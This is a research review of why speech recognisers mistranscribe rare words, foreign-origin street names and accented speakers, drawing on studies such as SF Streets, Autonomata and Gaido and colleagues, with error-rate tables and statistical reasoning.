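Koch and colleagues found that errors rose even more steeply as words became rarer. Their recogniser was trained on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of audiobooks and an equal amount of synthetic speech. On the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets, it substituted another word for 1.35% of the common words, 4.48% of the medium-frequency words and 58.82% of the rare words. Rare words made up about 1.2% of the words in the test set but accounted for a fifth of these substitutions.

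They also sorted the same errors by part of speech. The recogniser replaced 11.94% of proper nouns, compared with 5.92% of other nouns and 2.93% of verbs. Names were harder than other words, but this gap was much smaller than the one between rare and common words. Most of the names in the test must have been fairly frequent, because the program labelled about 5,500 words as proper nouns and only about 630 words of any kind were in the rare group.

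Frequency could explain most of the gap between names and other words. If all 370 errors on rare words were on names, the remaining names would have an error rate just under 6%, against about 4% for other words of medium frequency. Those names may also be less frequent than the other words in their group, which would explain some of the remaining gap. But if many of the rare words were not names, that gap would be larger. The program's labels are also doubtful, since it marked more than one word in ten as a proper noun, which seems too many for novels.

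Sudo and colleagues plotted error rates against the number of times a word occurs in training data. Without a name list, the smaller OWSM model did worst on words with fewer than about 50 occurrences. Most words are below or near that threshold, since 90% of the different words in their count occurred fewer than 100 times. By comparison, "the" and "and" each occurred more than 100,000 times.

The figure of 50 may not apply to other recognisers. It may not be exact even for this one, because Sudo and colleagues don't say which training data they counted. If they counted only LibriSpeech, which they used in their experiments, they left out a great deal of other speech that the original OWSM model had learned from. A word that counts as unseen in the plot could have appeared many times in that speech.

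### Are the recordings of rare words less clear?

People may stumble over words they don't know. If a reader mumbles "Peschiera", a recogniser could fail because of the recording rather than because the name was missing from its training data. Borodin and colleagues could partly test this because all three recognisers were given the same recordings. Whisper or Wav2Vec2 correctly transcribed 54% of the words that OWSM missed in LibriSpeech and 55% of those it missed in FLEURS.

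In those cases the recording usually contained enough information, and the problem lay in OWSM. The exception is when a recogniser guesses an unclear word from the rest of the sentence.

The 54% covers missed words of every frequency. Judging by the table, the figure is lower for very rare words. OWSM missed 32.9% of them and all three recognisers missed 21.6%, so at least one other recogniser got the remaining 11.3% right, which is about a third of OWSM's misses. For common words the share was about two thirds. So all three recognisers are more likely to miss the same word when it is rare than when it is common.

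All three recognisers missed the same very rare word 21.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 3% expected if they had failed independently. Unclear recordings could explain this overlap, but so could similar training data, because a surname that is rare in one large collection of speech is likely to be rare in another. Wav2Vec2 and OWSM were both trained on LibriSpeech's training recordings.

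Some of the misses may occur even when the recogniser identifies the sounds correctly. When a character in a book says "hisself", recognisers tend to write "himself", which counts as an error. Names with several accepted spellings cause the same problem. A recogniser that writes "Bessie" for "Bessy" has the sound right, but the audio doesn't indicate which spelling the author chose. A human listening test would help to separate these cases from misrecognised sounds. Borodin and colleagues have prepared one for the synthetic speech but have not yet run it.

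So at least a third of OWSM's misses on very rare LibriSpeech words seem to come from the model. Nobody knows how many of the rest are due to the recording, the spelling, or all three models having too few training examples.

### Rare words are also unusual in other ways

A correlation between rarity and errors doesn't prove that rarity causes the errors. Rare words are also more likely to be foreign, to have irregular spellings and to have several pronunciations. They tend to be longer, which gives a recogniser more chances to make a mistake. Any of these differences could make "Peschiera" harder to recognise than "before", even for a recogniser trained on many examples of both.

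Linguists face a similar problem with unusual speech sounds. Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger (2026), in *Hard to Be Heard*, trained recognisers on 45 minutes of Archi speech and 75 minutes of Rutul, two endangered languages of the Caucasus with very large sets of consonants. They compared accuracy on each phoneme with its number of training examples.

The accuracy measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of both missed and wrongly added phonemes. For most models, the scores roughly followed an S-shaped curve:

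F1 = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training examples, L is the highest score the curve approaches, k sets its steepness, and x₀ is the value of x at which it reaches half of L. Very rare phonemes scored close to zero. The curve reached half of L at about 40 examples in Archi and 125 in Rutul, then kept rising before it levelled off. It usually explained 45–70% of the variation between phonemes.

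Akavarapu and colleagues conclude that many "complex" sounds are difficult mainly because they are rare. But complexity also predicted the results well. For Whisper on Rutul, the correlation between a sound's complexity and its average score was −0.92 across ten classes of sound. The complex sounds were mostly also the rare ones, so observing which sounds fail can't fully separate the two explanations. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to other languages, larger amounts of data or units other than phonemes. Given the S-curve, it is worth checking whether, for names, the first hundred or so examples help far more than the next thousand.

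### What happens when engineers add examples

A better test is to take words that a recogniser gets wrong, add examples of them to its training, and try again. The words are just as foreign or oddly spelled as before, so an improvement must come from the training.

In *Using Synthetic Audio to Improve The Recognition of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) used synthetic speech to train an Amazon voice-assistant recogniser on words missing from its original 2,300 hours of recorded requests. They found these words by searching later requests, where the two most frequent were "coronavirus" and "covid". They had a speech synthesiser read 6,500 requests containing such words in a single voice, then fine-tuned the recogniser on a mixture of 10% synthetic and 90% original recordings. They tested it on 4,300 other recordings of real users saying the new words.

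The error rate on requests with new words fell by 57%. Zheng and colleagues report error rates only relative to the original recogniser's rate on an ordinary sample of requests, which they set to 1:

| | Requests with new words | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.82 | 0.88 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.21 | 0.89 |

Before fine-tuning, the error rate was 1.94 points higher on requests with new words than on other requests. The extra examples cut this gap to 0.32 points, a reduction of more than four fifths. The error rate on other requests barely changed, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the recogniser made fewer errors on requests with new words.

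A word can be very hard to recognise simply because it is new, even if it has no odd spelling or foreign sounds. "Coronavirus" sounds roughly the way it looks, and the recogniser's fragments could spell the whole word. Yet the original recogniser got it right only once in the 6,500 requests. After fine-tuning, its error rate on the word fell by 87% in the test recordings.

Examples may not help every name as much. "Coronavirus" and "covid" were so frequent that they may have dominated the average. Users probably also repeated the same requests, such as asking for the latest case numbers, so the recogniser could have learned whole phrases as well as single words. Still, Zheng and colleagues found that recognition improved for some words with only a few examples, and generally improved more for words with many.

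Recordings of real people worked better than the synthetic voice. When the researchers replaced the synthetic readings with the original recordings of the same requests, the error rate on new words in the test fell by at least a further 32%. The text was identical, so the difference came from the sound. Real recordings include different speakers, room noise and perhaps more than one pronunciation of a word.

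Huber and Waibel (2024) tested a smaller number of examples in *Continuously Learning New Words in Automatic Speech Recognition*. Their new words included people's names, acronyms, products, places and laws. The original recogniser was trained on 5,433 hours of speech but scored an F1 of only 0.402 on these words. It hardly ever wrote a new word that nobody had said, so this score means it found about a quarter of them.

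Huber and Waibel kept one recording of each word for the test and used the others for training. Most words had only one training recording. The researchers repeated the training recordings so often that sentences with new words made up about half of each batch. Performance improved after training, and was better for words with two or three recordings than for those with one. Four or five recordings brought no further improvement, although few words had that many. Performance was better for people's names than for the miscellaneous group of products, places and laws, but worse than for acronyms.

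In a second experiment, the recogniser transcribed 66 computer science lectures. For each lecture, it received a list of unfamiliar words from the slides and then trained on its own transcripts of sentences containing those words. Once a word had come up often enough, the recogniser could find it without the list more than 80% of the time in later lectures. The true figure may be lower because Huber and Waibel had no complete transcript to check against and counted only occurrences that at least one of their systems had found.

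Neither study chose at random which words got more examples, so the words that came up often in the lectures may have been easier than those that came up once. Comparing the same words before and after training still gives good evidence that examples help, but comparing words that had few examples with words that had many gives weaker evidence.

A related experiment tested speech synthesis, the reverse of recognition. The spelling of many Japanese words doesn't show how to pronounce them, so a synthesiser has to learn the readings one by one. *Quantifying and Bridging the Spoken–Written Vocabulary Gap in Japanese TTS* (2026) reports that a model trained only on podcasts stayed at around 50% accuracy on a set of rare words, however much of the podcast data it had trained on. A model trained on data with many examples of rare readings, a median of 697 for each targeted reading, rose from 65.3%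 early in training to 88.7% at the end. The podcasts contained too few examples of the rare words, and adding more podcasts wouldn't have fixed this. Similarly, thousands more hours of ordinary conversation may do little to improve a recogniser's accuracy on street names.

For street names, the closest thing to such an experiment is the fine-tuning by Zhou and colleagues. Training on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings improved accuracy by nearly 60%, relative to the original models, for people whose primary language isn't English. But the synthetic voices imitated speakers of other languages, so the models received more examples of both the names and the accents, and we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

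### Low expectation or too little practice?

Adding transcribed recordings of a word to the training data gives the recognizer more examples of how the word sounds and also makes it more likely to predict the word. A few studies change only one of these factors, or come close to doing so.

Wang, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition*, used a recogniser that turns sound into letters and is only weakly influenced by which text is likely. They kept the recogniser fixed and added a separate language model to help choose between candidate transcripts. They then measured the share of letters the recogniser got wrong in words that had never occurred in its training transcripts. The table shows the results with Qwen-3, one of three language models in the study.

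| Letters wrong in unseen words | LibriSpeech, easier set | LibriSpeech, harder set | Speakers with speech disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 18.05% | 17.77% | 40.64% |
| With language model | 18.05% | 20.16% | 38.21% |
| With language model and new words added | 16.27% | 17.53% | 36.58% |

On the harder LibriSpeech set, the language model reduced the overall word error rate from 3.39% to 3.24% but increased errors on unseen words, as the "Sloat" calculation would predict. The model assigned high probabilities to likely ordinary words, so those words sometimes replaced the correct letters. The other two language models also increased errors on unseen words in this set.

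Most of the errors on unseen words, however, occurred in the step from sound to spelling. Even without a language model, the recogniser got nearly 18% of the letters in these words wrong, compared with about 1% of all letters in the same test set. Adding the language model, which gives unseen words a low probability, raised that error rate by only two to three percentage points. Some of the errors may also come from unclear recordings or irregular spellings, and only 135 sentences in the harder set contained unseen words.

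In the table's last row, the researchers changed the language model's expectations without retraining the recogniser. Their software looked for places where the sound did not match what the language model predicted. It added a new entry to the language model's vocabulary, with up to five possible spellings, and reused it if the word seemed to come up later. The researchers did not tell the software which words were new or how to spell them. On the harder LibriSpeech set, this reversed the increase in errors caused by the language model, but left the error rate almost where it had started.

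Koch and colleagues used much more text, the large collection of books that contains every word in their rare group, to train a second model to correct the recogniser's transcripts. The corrections reduced the share of rare words with substitutions from 58.82% to 49.92%. This is a relative reduction of 15%, compared with 20% for common words and 23% for words of medium frequency.

One sentence in their test mentions a "Father Mestienne" twice. The recogniser wrote "meieen's" the first time and "maieienneen" the second. Working from the transcript alone, the corrector changed both to "Mahommed". When it also used the recogniser's sound-based scores, it changed both to "Maien". In each case, it made the two spellings consistent but got the name wrong.

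Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that the missing knowledge belongs in the parts of the network that turn the encoder's output into text. When they froze the encoder and trained only those parts, the error rate on requests with new words was 1.22, practically the same as the 1.21 in their best version. So the encoder already captured enough of the sound of most new words. Before this training, the later parts had not learned to connect that sound with the right sequence of fragments, or gave the sequence too low a probability. Those parts handle both jobs, so the experiment can't show which of the two improved.

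A general hint about the subject doesn't seem to be enough. Zhou and colleagues told Whisper and Phi-4 in advance that the user would give a location as an address. The models then wrote street names more often, but usually the wrong ones, and accuracy hardly changed. In the invented example, such a hint would make "slope" less likely, but it would also favour every other street name that sounds somewhat like "Sloat".

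A language model can help with rare words when the speech is hard to understand. For speakers with speech disabilities, all three language models that Wang, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues tried reduced the errors in words the recogniser had not seen in training. The recogniser alone got about 40% of the letters in those words wrong, so the language models had many more errors to correct. They had also been trained on far more text than the recogniser's transcripts, so they may have already seen some of the words that were new to the recogniser.

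## Why do names of foreign or historical origin cause errors?

The spelling of "coronavirus", which was new to Amazon's recogniser, is a fair guide to its sound, but the spelling of many street names isn't. San Franciscans call Gough Street "Goff", and anyone who has only heard the name could reasonably write it that way. In older recognisers, which looked words up in a pronunciation dictionary, this mismatch caused many errors, and adding the right pronunciations removed most of them. There is much less evidence for current recognisers, partly because foreign names also tend to be rare, which makes the effects of origin and rarity hard to separate.

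### How a name's spelling and sound come apart

English speakers turned the Spanish *vaquero* into "buckaroo" and changed the spelling to match. A street named after a person normally keeps the spelling of that person's name, but the people who live nearby settle on one or more pronunciations they find easy.

Arguello Boulevard is named after José Darío Argüello, a Californian pioneer. PureWow's *10 San Francisco Words You're Probably Mispronouncing* recommends "are-gway-oh", notes that "are-gwell-oh" is more common, and lists "are-goo-el-oh" as a mistake. The street's spelling has lost the two dots over the "u", which in Spanish show that the "u" is pronounced separately. Even a Spanish reader who had never heard of Argüello would therefore say something like "ar-geh-yo", which matches none of the three versions.

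Junipero Serra was an eighteenth-century Spanish missionary. For the boulevard named after him, PureWow accepts both "you-ni-pear-oh" and "hoo-ni-pear-oh" and adds that more or less anything goes. In Baghdad by the Bay SF's *Juniper-Serra Or How To Talk Like A San Franciscan*, a long-time resident remembers the name as "Juniper-serra", run together as one word. Long Beach, near Los Angeles, has a Junipero Avenue, pronounced either "wan-a-PEAR-oh" or "hoo-NEE-pe-roe" according to PBS SoCal. So the name can begin with the sound of an English "y", "h", "j" or "w", depending on the speaker and the city.

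The guide gives "say-sar cha-vez" as the pronunciation of Cesar Chavez, the labour leader, and lists "see-zer sha-vez" as the mistake. A caller who says "see-zer" has correctly pronounced the word "Caesar", so a recogniser is likely to write that instead of "Cesar".

O'Shaughnessy Boulevard shares its name with Michael M. O'Shaughnessy, the city engineer who directed construction of a large dam in the Sierra Nevada. The surname is an English version of the Irish Ó Seachnasaigh. English speakers usually say roughly "oh-shaw-nuh-see". The "gh" is silent, though it is pronounced "f" in Gough. Even people who know the name well can misspell it. The website of SFPUC, the San Francisco utility that owns the dam, has "O'Shaugnessy" in one place and the correct spelling elsewhere on the same page.

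These accounts come from local writers rather than surveys, so they show which pronunciations exist but not how common each one is. They also show that a name's language of origin doesn't determine how people say it. PBS SoCal notes that Rodeo Drive in Beverly Hills has kept its Spanish stress, while Cañon Drive has become "Cannon" and Ximeno "ex-ZIM-ah-no". PureWow recommends pronouncing the "ll" in Vallejo like a "y", but The Bold Italic's *Who Changed the Pronunciation of California Cities?* gives "vuh-LAY-ho" as the usual local pronunciation for the city of Vallejo.

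Some people deliberately choose between the Spanish and English pronunciations. One Californian told The Bold Italic that saying city names the Spanish way kept him in touch with his native language. In the same article, Justin Davidson, a linguist at Berkeley, said his research so far doesn't strongly suggest that young English-dominant speakers are adopting the Spanish forms. Reynaldo Macias of UCLA told LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, that some indigenous names were adapted first to Spanish and later to English. A recogniser for California will therefore have to handle several pronunciations of the same name for the foreseeable future.

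### From mismatch to error

An end-to-end recogniser that learned to spell from English transcripts will tend to use English spellings for foreign names too. Gaido, Negri and Turchi (2022), in *Who Are We Talking About?*, found this in speeches from the European Parliament. Their recogniser, trained on English speech, wrote "Youngsen" for the Danish surname Jensen. The speaker presumably began the name with a "y" sound, as Danes do, and the recogniser used the letter that normally stands for that sound in English. It also turned "Ingrid Betancourt", a Colombian politician's name, into "English Tibetan core".

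"Youngsen" resembles the name, but "English Tibetan core" would be very hard to trace back to a person. Zhou and colleagues' lenient scoring already accepts misspellings that sound right. If foreign spelling contributes much to their 44% error rate, it must do so mainly by making the correct name score so low that the recognizer picks a different-sounding word.

Having several pronunciations also makes a name effectively rarer than its count in the training transcripts suggests. Suppose a recogniser's training data contains 30 recordings of "Arguello", pronounced "are-gwell-oh" in 18, "are-gway-oh" in 9 and "are-goo-el-oh" in 3. For a caller who uses the third pronunciation, the recogniser has only three close examples, rather than the 30 it would have if all the speakers had pronounced the name that way.

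Training a model on some names may not help it much with others. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-Base, a small version of Whisper, on synthetic recordings of street names that were not in the test. Overall accuracy on the San Francisco boulevards barely changed, ending at 46%. They point out that a street name's pronunciation can be specific to that name, which limits what carries over. This fits the Californian examples, since knowing that Gough is pronounced "Goff" doesn't help with O'Shaughnessy. But the result doesn't separate the effect of pronunciation from that of rarity, because the boulevard names were still just as rare in the training data.

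### How many American street names have foreign origins?

Zhou and colleagues estimate that 33% of street names in US cities, or about 58,000 of the 177,155 they analyzed, come from languages other than English. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to classify the names. They call this a small analysis and don't report how often the model's labels were right. Some names have no clear classification, such as O'Shaughnessy, which is Irish in origin but follows old-fashioned English spelling habits.

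A name's origin is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. "Marina" is easy, though it came into English from Italian or Spanish, while "Gough" is difficult even though it is a British surname.

The 33% measures how common such names are, not how often recognisers get them wrong. Zhou and colleagues suspect that foreign and historical names vary more in pronunciation, but don't give separate error rates for foreign and English names. If a third of the names in a test were foreign, an average error rate of 44% could come from 44% for both groups, or from 80% for the foreign names and 26% for the others.

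### Dictionaries of names

From 1993 to 1995, a European project called Onomastica tried to solve the problem by compiling pronunciation dictionaries of names in eleven languages. Telephone companies supplied names of people, towns, streets and businesses, according to INESC-ID's *ONOMASTICA*, and the project aimed for up to a million names per language. CORDIS, the European Commission's catalogue of research projects, lists another goal of writing letter-to-sound rules specifically for names in each language. The dictionaries also recorded the language of origin of names, which *Phonetic Transcription Standards for European Names*, by Schmidt, Fitt and colleagues, includes among the details that transcribers should mark.

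There were millions of names, too many to transcribe by hand. For the Norwegian part, software transcribed 556,499 names and trained phoneticians checked some of them, according to the National Library of Norway. A later project added Czech, Polish, Ukrainian and five other languages of central and eastern Europe. The language-resource registry ISLRN lists that project as having 1,783,390 transcriptions of 1,705,653 names, so at most 77,737 names, fewer than one in twenty, can have had a second pronunciation. A dictionary of that kind would probably have contained only one pronunciation of Arguello and lacked any others that callers used.

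### Dutch speakers reading foreign names

People differ in how far they adapt a foreign name to their own language. Stouten and Martens (2007), in *Recognition of foreign names spoken by native speakers*, describe a range from completely native to completely foreign pronunciation. The Dutch-Flemish project Autonomata recorded this variation so that engineers could test recognisers on it. According to *The AUTONOMATA Spoken Names Corpus*, by van den Heuvel, Martens and colleagues, the project chose names that would reveal the main pronunciation differences a navigation system has to handle. It recorded 240 people, half of them Dutch speakers and the rest from English, French, Moroccan and Turkish backgrounds. Each person read 181 names of people, streets and cities, about two thirds of them Dutch and the others English, French, Moroccan or Turkish.

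*How speaker tongue and name source language affect the automatic recognition of spoken names* (Réveil, Martens and D'hoore, 2009) used these recordings to test a commercial recogniser from Nuance. The recogniser had to pick each name from a fixed list of 3,540. At first, its dictionary contained one pronunciation per name, which software had produced with Dutch spelling rules. The researchers then added other pronunciations and changed the acoustic model. The table shows the share of names that the recogniser got wrong when native Dutch speakers read them. Error rates were usually higher for speakers of other languages, even on Dutch names.

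| Pronunciations and acoustic model | Dutch names | English and French names | Turkish and Moroccan names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch spelling rules, Dutch acoustic model | 3.9% | 22.5% | 12.6% |
| English and French rules added, using the nearest Dutch sounds | 4.0% | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| Same rules, acoustic model trained on four languages | 4.9% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| German rules added | 5.2% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
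| Rules chosen according to each name's origin | 4.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Rules of all four languages, plus every pronunciation heard in the recordings | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.7% |

At first the recogniser missed English and French names almost six times as often as Dutch ones. Adding English and French spelling rules removed more than three quarters of the difference, even though the acoustic model was still purely Dutch. In about 95% of the cases where recognition of an English or French name improved, the recogniser had matched the pronunciation from that name's own language. Most Dutch speakers evidently knew enough English and French to pronounce such names roughly as in the original language, and the original dictionary lacked those pronunciations.

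The Turkish and Moroccan names were less familiar to Dutch speakers, yet the recogniser initially made fewer errors on them than on the English and French names. A better explanation than unfamiliarity is that a foreign name that sounds nothing like the local ones has fewer local names to be confused with. When the recogniser missed an English or French name, it chose a Dutch name 60% of the time, compared with only 40% for Turkish and Moroccan names. Réveil and colleagues had first suspected that people fell back on Dutch spelling rules for names they didn't know, but the transcriptions showed no such tendency.

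German rules helped with Turkish and Moroccan names mainly because of the letter "u". Dutch rules give it the vowel of "mud" or a French "u", whereas many Dutch speakers read names like "Curukluk Sokagi" with an "oo", as German rules predict. The system didn't need Turkish or Arabic rules. But the extra pronunciations and the broader acoustic model raised errors on Dutch names from 3.9% to 5.2%. Telling the system where each name came from, so that it gave Dutch names only Dutch pronunciations, reversed most of that increase.

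In the last row, the dictionary also contains every pronunciation that listeners transcribed while checking the recordings, bringing the average to 11.3 pronunciations per name. Foreign names then had lower error rates than Dutch names. This is a best case, because the dictionary included transcriptions of the test recordings themselves. The Dutch names also had more Dutch competitors on the list, which may be why they had the highest error rate. Still, foreign names don't seem to be any harder to recognise than local ones when the dictionary contains the pronunciations people actually use.

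The recogniser in this experiment chose from a fixed list, so how often a name occurs in ordinary text should have mattered little. Rarity in text is therefore a poor explanation for the jump from 3.9% to 22.5%. However, the acoustic model's training data contained few foreign sounds, which is another kind of rarity. Training the model on four languages lowered the error rate on English and French names from 8.5% to 5.9%.

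### Mapping foreign sounds onto English ones

Google's engineers applied a similar idea to voice assistants, whose users ask for foreign places and songs in the middle of an English sentence. In *Cross-lingual Phoneme Mapping for Language Robust Contextual Speech Recognition*, Patel, Li and Cho (2018) wanted to reuse existing dictionaries for other languages. A French dictionary lists French phonemes, but an English recogniser has no model for some of them, so each one needs a nearest English equivalent. Patel and colleagues had software learn the table of equivalents from synthetic speech, whereas a human expert had drawn it up in Autonomata. The recogniser could then add foreign names with their converted pronunciations while it was running.

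End-to-end models made foreign names harder to recognise, because they output fragments of words and have no built-in way to use a name's pronunciation. In *Phoneme-Based Contextualization for Cross-Lingual Speech Recognition in End-to-End Models*, Hu, Bruguier and colleagues (2019) built a recogniser that could use both phonemes and word fragments, then converted the phonemes of foreign place names into similar English ones. On a test of foreign place names, it performed 16% better than a system that matched names by their letters alone, and 8% better than one that used word fragments alone. Recognition of ordinary English became slightly worse.

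All three systems received the names in advance, so the comparison shows how much a pronunciation helps when the recogniser already has the spelling. The gain is much smaller than in Autonomata, where errors on English and French names fell by more than half. The two tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but an end-to-end model may already handle some variation in pronunciation because it is trained on recordings rather than relying on a single dictionary entry.

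### Names that are equally common

End-to-end recognisers might get foreign names wrong simply because these names are rarer in English training data. Gaido and colleagues tried to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of foreign origin. They trained small recognisers on English speech from the European Parliament and TED talks, then looked up the nationality of every person named in a test set of parliamentary speeches. The share of name words transcribed correctly was 52.4% for people from the UK and 35.8% for everyone else. The UK names also appeared more often in the training data, 46 times on average compared with 22.

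To correct for this, the researchers removed recordings with UK names from the training data until the two averages matched. They did this three times with different random selections and averaged the results. Accuracy was then 42.9% for UK names and 29.1% for the others. The gap shrank only from 16.6 to 13.8 percentage points, and they concluded that nationality itself affects accuracy. They also trained systems that translate English speech directly into French, Spanish or Italian, and accuracy was 3 to 10 points higher for UK names in all three.

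The test is too small to support that conclusion firmly. Judging from the percentages, only 21 of the 130 name words belonged to people from the UK, so the gap of 13.8 points amounts to about three words. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −9 to 37 points. The translation systems add little certainty because they were trained on mostly the same recordings and tested on largely the same names.

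Matching the groups' average frequencies also doesn't rule out frequency as the cause of the gap. Gaido and colleagues found that the recogniser got 55.8% of name words right if they occurred at least three times in the training data, but only 4.6% of rarer ones. Two groups of names could both average 20 occurrences, one because every name occurs 20 times and the other because half occur 40 times and half never occur. If accuracy depended only on that three-occurrence threshold, it would be about 56% in the first group and 30% in the second, even if origin had no effect. A better test would match individual names by frequency.

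The same researchers then added speech in eight other European languages to the training data. If unfamiliar links between sounds and letters are the problem, accuracy should improve most on names from the added languages. It did, although not by much, rising from 33% to 50%, or about five more words out of 30. Names from languages that were still missing hardly improved, from 36.7% to 39.2%. But UK names also gained 14 points, which better knowledge of Polish or Portuguese spelling can't easily explain. The new recordings also came from the European Parliament, where speakers of every language mention many of the same politicians. The recogniser may have improved because it learned how Portuguese spelling works, or just because some of the names appeared more often in its training data.

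## Why does the same name fail more often for some speakers?

Everyone in SF Streets read the same 29 names, so the names alone can't explain why speech recognition models did better with some people. On average, the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested got 64% of the names right for people whose only primary language was English, and 46% for people with other primary languages. Accent probably causes much of this gap, although the lower figure comes from only ten people. The researchers later used synthetic speech to make a small model far more accurate, but the improvement may have come more from learning the street names than from learning the accents.

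### The three groups of speakers

Participants could give more than one primary language. Nineteen gave only English, 49 gave English and at least one other language, and ten gave only languages other than English.

The 46% accuracy must describe only the ten people who didn't list English, although the paper sometimes contrasts English-only speakers with everyone else. If 19 people averaged 64% and the other 59 averaged 46%, overall accuracy would be about 50%, but Zhou and colleagues report 56% (an error rate of 44%). The people who listed English and another language therefore averaged about 55%, or about 63% if the lower overall error rate from Together AI is the right one. So it isn't clear whether they did any worse than people who listed only English.

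The gap between the English-only and non-English groups appeared in the models of all four companies. Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or age.

### How much ten speakers can show

The 15 models produced 4,350 transcripts of the non-English group, but the group had only ten speakers. If two of them had poor microphones, every model would have trouble with the same 58 recordings. A confidence interval should allow for these shared errors.

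Zhou and colleagues calculated 95% intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 10,000 random samples from their data, with repeats allowed within each sample, and recalculated the accuracy for each one to see how much it varied. They don't state whether they drew whole speakers or single recordings, which makes a big difference to the intervals.

For one model, drawing single recordings would give the gap a standard error of roughly

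√(0.64 × 0.36 / 551 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 290) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

where 551 and 290 are the numbers of recordings from the two groups. The interval would run from about 11 to 25 points. Drawing speakers gives a wider interval, which depends on how much people in the same group differ. If their accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is

15 × √(1/19 + 1/10) ≈ 5.9 percentage points

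and the interval runs from about 6 to 30. It would include zero only if the standard deviation were above about 23 points, which would be a very wide spread. The gap is therefore probably real, but 18 points is a rough estimate of its size.

The researchers' other recordings can't answer this question. The public version of SF Streets has 12 English-only and 14 non-English speakers, and some of them are the same people as before. US Streets has no English-only speakers, so it can't show a gap between the two groups. Its very high error rate may be partly due to who read the names.

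### Primary language is a rough guide to accent

Someone who speaks mainly Spanish at home can have an ordinary Californian accent in English, while recognisers make many errors on some native speakers' accents. Ginjala and colleagues compared speakers using the recordings Americans made on their phones, in which everyone read the same sentences. Whisper-large-v3 got 8.2% of words wrong for people whose first language was English, but 3.8% for people whose first language was Mandarin. The researchers attribute this to the larger share of Black and Native American speakers in the English group. All nine of their models made the most errors on Black speakers.

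Zhou and colleagues asked participants about race but compared accuracy only by language, gender and age, so their language groups may differ in other ways that affect accuracy. The non-English group may also have been less familiar with English spelling and guessed more of the pronunciations, although the researchers listened to the recordings and judged that mispronunciation was unlikely to explain the errors. In the Dutch Autonomata recordings, speakers of other languages also had higher error rates on most names.

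### Do names widen the gap?

Recognisers also make more errors on ordinary words for speakers with certain accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with southern British English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented compared with American English. The gap shrank reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets.

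The 18-point gap for street names falls in the middle of that range. But Metzger and colleagues deliberately looked at the worst-served accent, and a few weak recognisers raised their averages. On one accent, for example, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than the model released before it. Comparisons between different sets of recordings can exaggerate the effect of accent even more. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a WER of 38% for Whisper Large on Nepali-accented English and 3% on LibriSpeech, but the two datasets also differ in text and recording conditions.

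Three other studies make closer comparisons. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of native English speakers from Washington State saying "write ___ today" with an ordinary word in the gap. Ginjala and colleagues tested sentences from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) includes results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on three accents.

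| Recogniser and material | Errors, reference group | Errors, other group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, San Francisco street names | 36% (English only) | 54% (other primary languages) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Four commercial services in 2022, single ordinary words | 15% (white) | 20–23% (Black, Chicano and Yakama) | 5–8 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Whisper-large-v3, read sentences | 7.5% (US accent) | 19.0% (Indian accent) | 11.5 | 2.5 |
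| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, read sentences | 5.8% (US accent) | 7.8% (Indian accent) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, recordings without noise | 6.7% (US accent) | 7.2% (Indian accent) | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The gap for street names is the largest in the table in percentage points but unremarkable as a ratio. The two measures often disagree when error rates differ a lot. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these measures on Dutch recognisers. One change to the training data lowered WER from 23.7% to 19.9% for native speakers' phone conversations and from 59.4% to 54.4% for non-native adults talking to a machine. The gap narrowed from 35.7 to 34.5 points, but the ratio rose from 2.5 to 2.7.

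An invented example shows how an accent could produce a much larger gap in points for names. Suppose the sound favours a common word over its nearest rival by 20 to 1, and the learned text expectation favours it by 10 to 1. Together the odds are 200 to 1. For a rare street name, the sound might favour the right answer by 500 to 1 while the text expectation is 100 to 1 against it, leaving odds of 5 to 1. Now an accent makes the sound ten times weaker as evidence in both cases:

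| | Odds without the accent | Probability | Odds with the accent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 200 to 1 | 99.5% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Rare street name | 5 to 1 | 83% | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The accent weakened the acoustic evidence equally for both words, but only the street name now scores below a competing word. So if the gap between speakers is wider for names, that doesn't necessarily mean the accent distorts names more than other words.

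In ordinary speech with an Indian accent, about half of Whisper-large-v3's errors were words that nobody had said, often the same phrase repeated. Without such errors, its WER would be about 9.4% for Indian accents and 6.5% for US accents. That gap is only about 3 points, which makes the gap for street names look unusually wide.

The single-word recordings suggest the opposite. Only one of the three words in "Write ___ today" changes. If Scott and colleagues scored the whole phrase and nearly all the errors fell on the changing word, a difference of 5 to 8 points in WER would mean a difference of 15 to 24 points for that word. Ordinary words without helpful context would then show about the same difference between speakers as street names. Accents can remove the sounds that identify a short word. If a speaker drops the last consonant of "test", a recogniser may write "tess", and a caller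 who drops the "t" in "Sloat" says something close to "slow". Scott and colleagues had only four speakers in each ethnic group, though their statistical test allowed for differences between individuals.

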